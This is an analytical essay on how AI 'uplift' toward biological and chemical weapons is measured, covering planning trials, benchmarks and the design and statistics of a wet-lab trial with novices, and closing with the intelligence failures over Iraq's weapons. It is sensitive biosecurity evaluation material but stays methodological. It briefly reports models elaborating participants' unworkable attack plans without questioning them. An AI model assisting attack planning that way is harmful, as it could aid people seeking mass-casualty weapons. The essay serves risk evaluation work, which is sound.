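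But deferring is a poor strategy for someone who has to act on the answers. When novices said they were 100% confident, those with LLMs were right only about 45% of the time, and those without about 35%. A confident mistake that would lose one mark on a test may waste weeks in a laboratory, and the beginner may not find out which of his many confident decisions caused the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce such use in realistic conditions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from participants not mentioning a problem, particularly as many of the questions came from public science benchmarks, which safeguards shouldn't block.

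### Plans by people with doctorates

In 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons experience, whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would call sub-experts.

In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a demanding piece of published virology. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

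Anthropic had said it would treat the result as notable if the average fell below 1.8, or 10% of the 18 possible failures. A simple calculation shows why the threshold has to be so low. If each mistake occurs independently 10% of the time, about 15% of plans will contain none of them. If each occurs 24% of the time, which gives an average of 4.3 mistakes, fewer than 1% of plans will contain none. Real mistakes are not independent, since careful people avoid most of them, but the calculation shows how plans can avoid about three-quarters of the mistakes on average and still almost never work.

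These groups were too small for fine comparisons. The ten people who used the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the people who used its successor, but they had four days to use their 16 hours while the others had three. Chance or the extra day could easily explain a difference of one failure, so the improvement with Mythos Preview is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In five runs without a person, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little to what it could do alone.

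In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to draw up a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. External graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and they thought the results were similar to those with earlier models. The model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the graders' assessment of uplift is an opinion rather than a measurement.

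A critical failure in a written plan wouldn't necessarily end a real project, because a capable team could discover the mistake when the step failed and go back to the model with the result. Participants in the trial spent their sixteen hours writing and had no chance to do this. But Anthropic stresses that even a perfect written procedure would be difficult to carry out, including for experts. The trial leaves out both the chance to learn from failure and the difficulty of the physical work, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

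### Amazon's trial of four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran by far the largest planning trial. Their 527 participants wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Most had taken at least one relevant university course, and none had finished a degree in the subject. The trial tested a model that Amazon had not yet released.

The participants in each field formed three groups. One planned with the model from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it on the first day and returned on a second day to revise their plans with its help. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure separately whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch and whether it helps them improve a plan they already have. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

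Amazon counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. Amazon then changed the model, and the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

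The most useful result may be one that Gupta and colleagues treat as secondary. Specialists also judged whether the instruction in the plans written with the model was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The share that reached this level was 19% for biological plans, 26% for nuclear, 68% for radiological and 69% for chemical. Yet the chemical plans, which had the highest share, showed no material uplift. So a model can give many answers that impress an expert without making its users' plans much better than those of people with a search engine. An expert tester who saw only the answers could not have known this.

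One weakness of the design is that nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so the revised plans may have improved just because people had another day to work on them. The extra day alone couldn't have produced the radiological finding, which also required plans written from scratch to improve. But it makes the partial result for chemical weapons hard to interpret, because that gain appeared only in revised plans, and only in operational matters such as avoiding the police.

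The demanding rule also means that a model could provide some uplift in biology and still be rated as providing "no material uplift". A model that greatly improved existing plans but didn't help with new ones would pass as safe. With about 45 people in each group and a correction for testing many measures, the trial would also have missed modest effects. Amazon's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, and neither company's results can be used to estimate how much the other's model helps, because they tested different models on different tasks and had different rules for what counted.

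### What these tests are worth

Ho and Berg conclude that such tests do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. In their June 2025 review of eight developers, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found that models had already reached the top of the scale on most public benchmarks. They argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous because the tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stronger protections that year, because the test results made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

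SecureBio has replied to criticism of this kind, though not to Ho and Berg by name. It writes benchmarks, so it has an interest in their reputation, but it concedes most of the objections and says that the link between scores and real harm is poorly understood. It argues that the alternatives are worse. Theoretical arguments won't persuade a sceptic, it says, and researchers can repeat a proper laboratory trial perhaps once a year, while new models appear every few months. It adds that benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, that they let researchers compare models, and that a low score can rule out a danger.

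Ho and Berg agree with SecureBio more than the exchange suggests. Both sides think that laboratory trials are better evidence than benchmarks, and that low scores are more informative than high ones. They differ in emphasis, because Ho and Berg want to know what the tests prove, while SecureBio wants evidence it can use when a decision is due. SecureBio is right that it makes no sense to dismiss a cheap test because an expensive one would be better. But its strongest argument, that benchmarks can rule out danger, works only when models fail them.

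Suppose one model in ten could really help a novice make a weapon, and every such model passes a certain test. Any model that fails is therefore harmless. At first, only 10% of harmless models pass, so the test correctly clears the other 90%, and a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 53%. A few years later, 95% of harmless models pass. Hardly any model fails, and a pass raises the chance of danger only from 10% to about 10.5%. The same questions are now nearly useless for telling dangerous models from harmless ones.

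The numbers are invented, but something similar has happened with the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic treats a score as notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, and its models rose from below that threshold to well above it within a year. But Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory with models from a generation that already beat the experts on the test. They found no significant gain in the completion rate, so passing the test is compatible with providing little uplift.

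Even the best models get many questions wrong, so the test can still show whether one model knows more virology than another. It can also rule out concern about a small or old model that fails. SecureBio hopes to link benchmarks to laboratory trials. If researchers record where one model's advice misled participants, they can write questions about the same mistakes and see whether the next model still makes them. A single expensive trial could then help researchers interpret many scores from cheaper benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and checking it would take several trials with clear differences between models.

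Developers have moved on to the harder question of whether their models can significantly help people produce new weapons. Anthropic already treats its leading models as able to help people with basic technical training produce known ones. It ruled out significant help with new weapons for Mythos Preview based mainly on the specialists' ratings and the attack plans. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for its successor, Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

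This evidence is slower to collect than a benchmark score and harder for outsiders to check. *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is an outside review of the next version, Mythos 5.1. It agrees that the model probably remains below the threshold for new weapons, but notes that this finding may rest on fewer than ten specialists, with only three for chemical weapons. It also questions one of the remaining automated tests. It estimates that the human competitors had between two and ten times the model's resources, so the score may understate the model's abilities. Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had let outsiders examine other risks, such as those from models acting on their own.

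## Laboratory trials of uplift and how to read them

Benchmarks, expert testing and planning trials involve no laboratory work. In a laboratory trial, people attempt physical tasks with or without a model, and scientists check what they made. Hong and colleagues ran the largest such trial so far over eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They found that LLMs did not significantly raise novices' completion rate.

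Rodriguez, Mak and Admans write in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some people took this result as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge is what holds beginners back, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. To judge between these explanations, we need to know how Hong and colleagues designed the trial, because almost every design choice could have raised or lowered the uplift they measured.

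Researchers have few agreed standards for uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 recommendations, adapted from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They make a useful checklist, although the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better research.

### Participants and the comparison group

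Hong and colleagues recruited adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant kinds of laboratory work. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Novices are the right people for testing the claim that a model could help someone without training. But a biology student already knows much of the vocabulary, and a model might add more or less for someone who doesn't. The participants also worked for an hourly wage and a bonus. A person set on mass murder might persist longer, but would have to work in secret.

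An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated or computer-literate might have picked the LLMs, and nobody could have separated the effect of those traits from the effect of the LLMs.

The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. The organisers blocked chatbots, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging. Blocking human help isolates the model's contribution and suits a threat model in which one person works alone.

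According to the 2026 guidelines, members of a control group may quietly use AI anyway, since it is freely available. This makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured uplift. It is easier to prevent when a trial is held in one building on supplied computers. Only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI tools, all occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

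The trial compared access to all the leading LLMs with access to the internet without any LLMs. That is the right comparison for testing whether LLMs as a whole have made novices more capable. But an official deciding whether to restrict one new model needs to know how much it adds to the models people already have. That increase is probably smaller, and nobody appears to have measured it in a laboratory.

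### Safeguards, training and harmless tasks

Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. With the filters on, a poor result might have meant only that the models refused to answer, as they sometimes did in RAND's early planning trial. Turning the filters off also makes a null result more reassuring, because the result then applies to attackers who have found a way past them. A trial with the filters on would instead test how safe the public product is.

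Participants could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they got two new ones when these came out in August. The 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the model version so that readers know exactly what the researchers tested. Hong and colleagues allowed changes for the sake of realism, since a real attacker would also switch to a better model. Their findings therefore describe a changing mixture of models, and participants had the newest ones only for the last weeks.

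Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to a group, so both groups had the same training, but four hours may not have been enough. About 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words). Heavier users did not do significantly better on cell culture, the only task with enough successes for a useful check, so using the models more may not have helped. METR, whose staff helped run the trial, notes that many people may be slow to learn to use these systems well. If so, the trial underestimates what a practised user could do.

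The tasks were harmless, and the organisers used unrelated biological materials for each one so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials but gave no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Participants had to work out what they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items.

The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because a real novice would have to set up a laboratory and buy everything without arousing suspicion, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had 39 four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study the subject at home, whereas an attacker could read all night and carry on for a year. We can't tell from these differences whether the trial overstates or understates the danger, and they may affect the two groups differently.

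### The measure of success and the people who judge it

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The argument for this measure is that failing at any one task would stop a person from making a virus. But few beginners will complete all three in eight weeks, and a trial with few successes provides little information. The best compromise is probably to keep the demanding measure and also record partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did.

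Researchers should name the main measure in advance, because a study with many outcomes will often produce an impressive result by luck. If LLMs had no effect, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" result about 64% of the time. Hong and colleagues registered their design publicly before the participants started, and their detailed analysis plan later, but before the analysts knew who had been in which group.

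The team had to make several changes to its plan. On the second day it relaxed the requirement for moving on from a warm-up exercise because so few people had met it. After the trial it lowered the target for the virus task because the laboratory had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original one. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. The team made these changes before comparing the two groups; making them afterward would have looked suspicious. Readers can see what changed in the registered plans and published amendments.

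Blinding protects the results in a similar way. The scientists who checked the samples did not know which group had produced them, because participants used code names such as "Wise Wolf" and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the groups together. Participants knew whether they had an LLM, which might have encouraged some and discouraged others, but both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so this probably didn't matter much.

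These precautions also help with conflicts of interest. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and staff at several of those companies helped with the design. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, but the blinding and registration can reassure a sceptical reader more than that statement can.

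### What the novices achieved

The table gives the share of each group that completed each task, from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's summary of the trial.

| Outcome | Internet alone | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Warm-up exercise | 78% | 82% |
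| Additional measurement task | 7% | 10% |

On the main measure, four people succeeded with LLMs and five without. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The cell culture results gave the most support to the view that LLMs help. The LLM group's success rate was 1.25 times the control group's, and it succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025).

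The benefit may well be real, but these P values are weaker evidence than they look. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so even useless LLMs would have had up to about a one in five chance of appearing to help with at least one. Analyzing only the people who kept attending can also bias the results if the LLMs affected who dropped out, though similar numbers left each group, so any bias is probably small. The 2026 guidelines set a threshold of P below 0.005 for treating a new claim about AI's effects as established, and neither result is close to meeting it.

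When the planners calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed that LLMs would raise success from 58.5% to 85.5% at DNA assembly, which depends heavily on computer analysis, but only from 53% to 58% at cell culture, which supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. In the trial, the LLM group did slightly worse at DNA assembly and more than 13 percentage points better at cell culture.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five tasks. It estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that LLMs provide some benefit is 85.5% under the same model.

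This estimate uses more of the data than the main measure, so it is probably a better guess at the size of the effect. But the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Pooling also assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, which is doubtful if the LLMs were good at explaining cell culture and bad at DNA assembly. A 1.4-fold gain could still matter, because gains at independent steps multiply, and three of them would raise the overall chance of success about 2.7-fold. For the actual core tasks, though, the model's estimate was only 1.32.

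Participants with LLMs also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the group without LLMs completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because a group that gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead. In a model that allowed for this, the probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

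LLMs seem to help beginners get started, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may eventually finish. But those people might instead reach the hardest step sooner and get stuck there. We can't learn from an eight-week trial which would happen to someone who had a year.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Because the internet group had only five successes, the trial was much less sensitive than planned.

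In groups of this size, luck can easily change the number of successes by two or three. The internet group had five successes, so the LLM group would have needed 13, about 17% of its members, for the difference to be significant on the team's statistical test. Even if LLMs had truly raised the success rate to 17%, the group would have fallen short of 13 roughly half the time.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

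n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without LLMs and p₂ is the rate with them. The 1.645 comes from testing only for an increase at the 5% significance level, and the 0.842 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting it. If p₁ is 6.6% and p₂ is 20%, n is about 76, the size of each group in this trial. So the trial could reliably detect only a rise to roughly 20% or more, about a tripling. The next table applies the same formula to other effects.

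| True effect of LLMs | Success rate with LLMs | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 9.2% | About 1,300 |
| Twofold | 13.2% | About 250 |
| Threefold | 19.8% | About 78 |
| Fivefold | 33% | About 25 |

Hong and colleagues' own calculation gives a similar result. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of participants who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

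Readers therefore can't judge the size of a trial without knowing its baseline success rate. With success rates near those the team expected, 150 people were enough to detect a doubling. At a baseline of 6.6%, detecting a doubling takes about 500 people. The stricter standard of P below 0.005 would nearly double that number.

### What "no significant difference" means

A null result means only that chance could plausibly explain the observed gap. It does not mean that the true effect is zero, and a small enough trial will often give a null result even when the effect is large.

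Suppose one airport's metal detector misses a third of knives and another's misses two-thirds. If neither alarm sounds, we have better evidence at the first airport that a passenger is unarmed. Likewise, the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds about two-thirds of the time, but it would have missed a fivefold increase in the success rate much less than a third of the time.

The confidence interval shows which effects a null result excludes. Here its upper limit is 2.62, so a fivefold increase is very unlikely, at least for these people, tasks and models. A twofold increase is well inside the interval, so the trial neither refutes nor supports the claim that LLMs double a novice's chance of success.

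To support a conclusion of "no important effect", evaluators can decide before a trial how large an effect would worry them, then check whether the whole interval lies below that size. The 2026 guidelines recommend considering this approach, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect. It usually requires many participants. But without a threshold set in advance, people can look at the same interval afterwards and cite whichever end supports their view.

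The guidelines also include a template for reporting a result without overstating it, which for this trial would read roughly as follows. Among novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 LLMs multiplied the rate of completing three harmless laboratory tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks. Applying this to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence. The trial supports this wording, but not the more memorable claim that "chatbots don't help novices build viruses".

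### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. Recorded forecasts are useful because a result often seems obvious once people know it. If everyone had expected a null result, they would have learned little from this one.

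The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated the LLMs. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because people with years of experience forget how hard the work was to learn.

The virologists' forecasts look better if we consider only the effect of the LLMs. Their two medians imply a 1.3-fold increase, close to Hong and colleagues' later estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a twofold increase. The match may be a coincidence, since there were only 17 virologists and dividing one median by another is a crude way to summarise their opinions. Still, a forecaster who badly misjudges how capable beginners are can be roughly right about how much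 a chatbot helps them.

After learning the results, many of the forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. They also predicted the LLM group's success rate if the trial were repeated. The median forecast was 7% with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range seems too narrow, since even for the 2025 models, four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from 2% to about 13%.

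### Where the LLM users went wrong

The completion rates don't show why the LLM group failed. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND then published an analysis of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the LLMs, which estimates how much those answers hurt performance in the DNA task.

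Before any hands-on work in that task, participants had to choose the right starting materials from a supplied set and pick a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 LLM users requested materials and that 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if most people knew what to do but couldn't do it.

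Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 of the 60 used the right materials, and four of those used the wrong method. That left 29 people who reached the hands-on step with a choice that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, or about 41%, compared with 21% of all 56.

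So fewer people failed at the hands-on work than the original figures suggested, and many of the other failures came from bad choices at the computer. This weakens the argument that the trial showed how little an LLM can do about missing laboratory skill. But the 29 were probably more careful or more able than those who chose wrongly, so we can't assume the others would also have succeeded 41% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues say that some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway.

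If we make that assumption for the sake of argument, correct advice could have made a large difference. If all 60 had reached the bench with a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the LLM group, compared with 18% of the internet group. That would be a substantial uplift on one task, but it wouldn't measure how many people would complete all three.

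These counts cover only the LLM users, so they don't show that the LLMs made people choose worse than they would have with a search engine. A person can ignore good advice, or ask a question so vague that good advice is unlikely. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

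That seems likely for the DNA task, where the errors were in the advice itself. It is less clear for the hands-on work. Both groups in the original trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, and LLM users' belief that the LLMs were helping them declined between weeks two and eight. Some of what participants needed may have been easier to learn by watching someone do it. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the forecast of a 7% completion rate remains untested.

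### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study had already shown how hard it is to choose a suitable task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure, five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five with the internet alone.

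On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without. (The paper's text and table give different numbers for the internet group's successes on the second attempt, but the same total.) Even the first result is weak evidence, since a gap at least that large in o1's favour would arise about a quarter of the time if the model made no difference. With five people in each group, one group would need at least four more successes than the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

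The staff also offered help to anyone who was stuck, including with writing a prompt for the model. This kept the participants moving and let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but it probably made the two groups more alike. The researchers also thought the task was too easy, because people without AI mostly managed it.

They recommend choosing a task that few or no people can complete without AI. If nobody in an internet group of 76 had succeeded, five successes among 77 LLM users would have been enough for statistical significance, instead of the 13 that Hong and colleagues would have needed. But if a task is so hard that hardly anyone in either group succeeds, even a helpful model will appear useless. The ideal task is nearly impossible without the model and manageable with it, and researchers can't be sure they have found one until they test it on people.

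Splitting the work into separate segments reduces this problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest letting participants who fail one segment start the next, so that researchers learn about every stage. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, participants couldn't attempt the virus task until they had succeeded at cell culture, so anyone who failed at cell culture provided no information about the virus task.

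The Los Alamos researchers go further and argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance at all, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record exactly where participants go wrong and how they use the model. These records can show problems that a success rate would not. In an early version of the study, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speak kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

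Their advice conflicts with the 2026 guidelines, which call for enough participants to meet a strict standard of significance. Detailed observations may well be more useful for deciding how to improve a safeguard or a benchmark, and the transcript analysis shows how much they can add. But an official who has to decide whether a model gives novices a dangerous advantage needs some idea of how large the advantage is, and a study of ten people can't provide that, however closely they are observed. A large trial can collect both kinds of evidence if the organisers plan for it, and the guidelines recommend keeping chat logs and interviewing participants.

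### Cost, timing and the trials nobody has run

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took four people more than a year of concentrated work. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that another set of biology benchmarks cost $2.9 million, so a laboratory trial doesn't always cost more to set up than a benchmark. METR thinks a shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

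Timing is harder to fix. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week study. METR proposes running trials about twice a year alongside the quicker tests. The trials would show whether the quick tests are good predictors, and a company could strengthen its safeguards if a trial showed they were too weak. As METR points out, this works only for releases that a company can reverse, so a developer publishing a model's weights would need the evidence beforehand.

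Recruiting only a new LLM group and comparing it with the internet group from 2025 would save money, but it would lose the benefit of random assignment. The new recruits might have more experience, the staff might have become better at running the tasks, and people in general might have become more skilled with computers. Any of these could be mistaken for uplift from the new models. The 2025 results are more useful for planning, because they show how low a baseline to expect and therefore how many people to recruit.

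The most serious gap concerns people with training. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of whether LLMs help biologists work outside their specialties, although Anthropic has studied written plans by people with doctorates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, suggests that experts may use AI to cross into neighbouring fields. Hong and colleagues also think that trained people may get more from LLMs than novices do. If so, the 2025 trial, which studied novices, tested the people LLMs were least likely to help.

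METR lists several reasons why trials with experts are harder. Experts are more difficult to recruit, particularly in teams. If the threat is that they might develop something new, researchers have no established procedure against which to judge success. Work closer to real weapons development also needs stricter oversight. These problems are smaller when a biologist attempts an established, harmless procedure in an unfamiliar field, and such a trial could use the same kinds of checks as the novice trial.

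## Four capability claims that were later checked

Nobody yet knows who is right about LLMs and biological weapons, so we can't use that dispute to learn which ways of judging a claim are reliable. Some other disputes have been settled, or nearly settled, because the claims could eventually be checked. American intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002, but they were right about an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet Union in 1979. A physics experiment seemed to show that a new kind of bomb might be possible, but later experiments failed to replicate the result. The claim that AI systems can carry out cyber attacks on their own has largely held up, although the evidence still has gaps.

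### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies gave policymakers a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called National Intelligence Estimate. FAS's *Key Judgments* (2002), a copy of the declassified extracts from the Federation of American Scientists, shows how sure the agencies were. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons. (These phrases describe the analysts' trust in their own judgement, which is not always how readers take them.)

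The agencies also wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. For instance, they said they knew little about the chemical stockpile but still estimated it at 100 to 500 metric tons. The public saw only part of this in October 2002, when the agencies published a version that left out some of the wording. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the omitted wording, which the White House released in July 2003, after the invasion.

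The biological claim depended mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, later traced the evidence in its *Case Study* of Iraq. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball. Three other people supplied one report each, and the estimate attributed the finding to multiple sources. The agency had already warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

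If a source is three times as likely to report mobile laboratories when they exist as when they don't, one report raises the probability that they exist from 50% to 75%. Reports from four independent sources raise it to about 99%. If three of the four sources are worthless, the probability goes back to 75%. A hundred reports from one man don't raise it much above 75% either, because if he is lying in the first, he is probably lying in the rest.

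Analysts checked Curveball's story and found the technical details plausible and consistent with what they already believed, and the estimate described him as credible. But a liar who knew some engineering could pass that test as easily as an honest witness. Checking whether he had seen what he described would have been a better test, but the foreign service refused to give the Americans direct access to him. One American official did meet him, in May 2000, and reported that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none.

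One piece of evidence tested Curveball's story. He had described the path the mobile units took through a particular site, but imagery showed a wall across it. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

Analysts reasoned in a similar way about Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought these were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they treated even contrary facts as support.

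Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but thought there was too little evidence of a coherent programme and declined to predict when he might get them. It agreed with experts at the Department of Energy that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and it called the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The documents behind that claim later turned out to be forgeries. The Air Force's intelligence director doubted that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents, because the new drone's small size suggested it was for reconnaissance.

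The dissenters were right, but they did not dispute everything. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The key judgments record no dissent on whether Iraq had biological weapons, a claim that depended heavily on Curveball. Agreement among agencies is weak evidence when they have all read reports from the same source.

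Doubts about Curveball grew inside the CIA after October. One division chief told the commission that a representative of the foreign service had warned him over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. Nobody told Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, about these doubts before he described Iraq's biological weapons to the United Nations in February 2003. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, notes that this part of his speech relied mainly on Curveball.

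The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, pointed out that, by the commission's own account, two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability lost their positions for "causing waves". At least one of them raised his doubts after the invasion, so his treatment can't explain the estimate, but it suggests that the agency did not welcome such doubts.

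### What the inspectors found, and why Saddam seemed to be hiding something

After the invasion, the United States sent a large team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the chapters that follow conclude that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed his undeclared chemical weapons the same year. The team found no mobile biological laboratories, and two captured trailers that the CIA had taken for laboratories were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. The agencies had been right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range, but according to the Arms Control Association, the commission told President Bush that they were "dead wrong" in almost all their other judgements.

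The Survey Group could not examine every munitions depot or account for up to 25 old biological bombs. Many of the officials it interviewed feared prosecution and had reason to lie. It could therefore have missed some forgotten leftovers, but hardly an active programme with hundreds of tons of chemical agents.

The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that Iraq could probably have produced large amounts of one chemical agent within three to six months. The agencies would have been roughly right to claim that he had the intention and some of the means, but they claimed that he had the weapons.

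Saddam's obstruction of inspectors had convinced many people that he was hiding something. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, told the Senate in 2004 that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Duelfer's team also found that until late 2002 many senior Iraqi officers were unsure whether the weapons existed.

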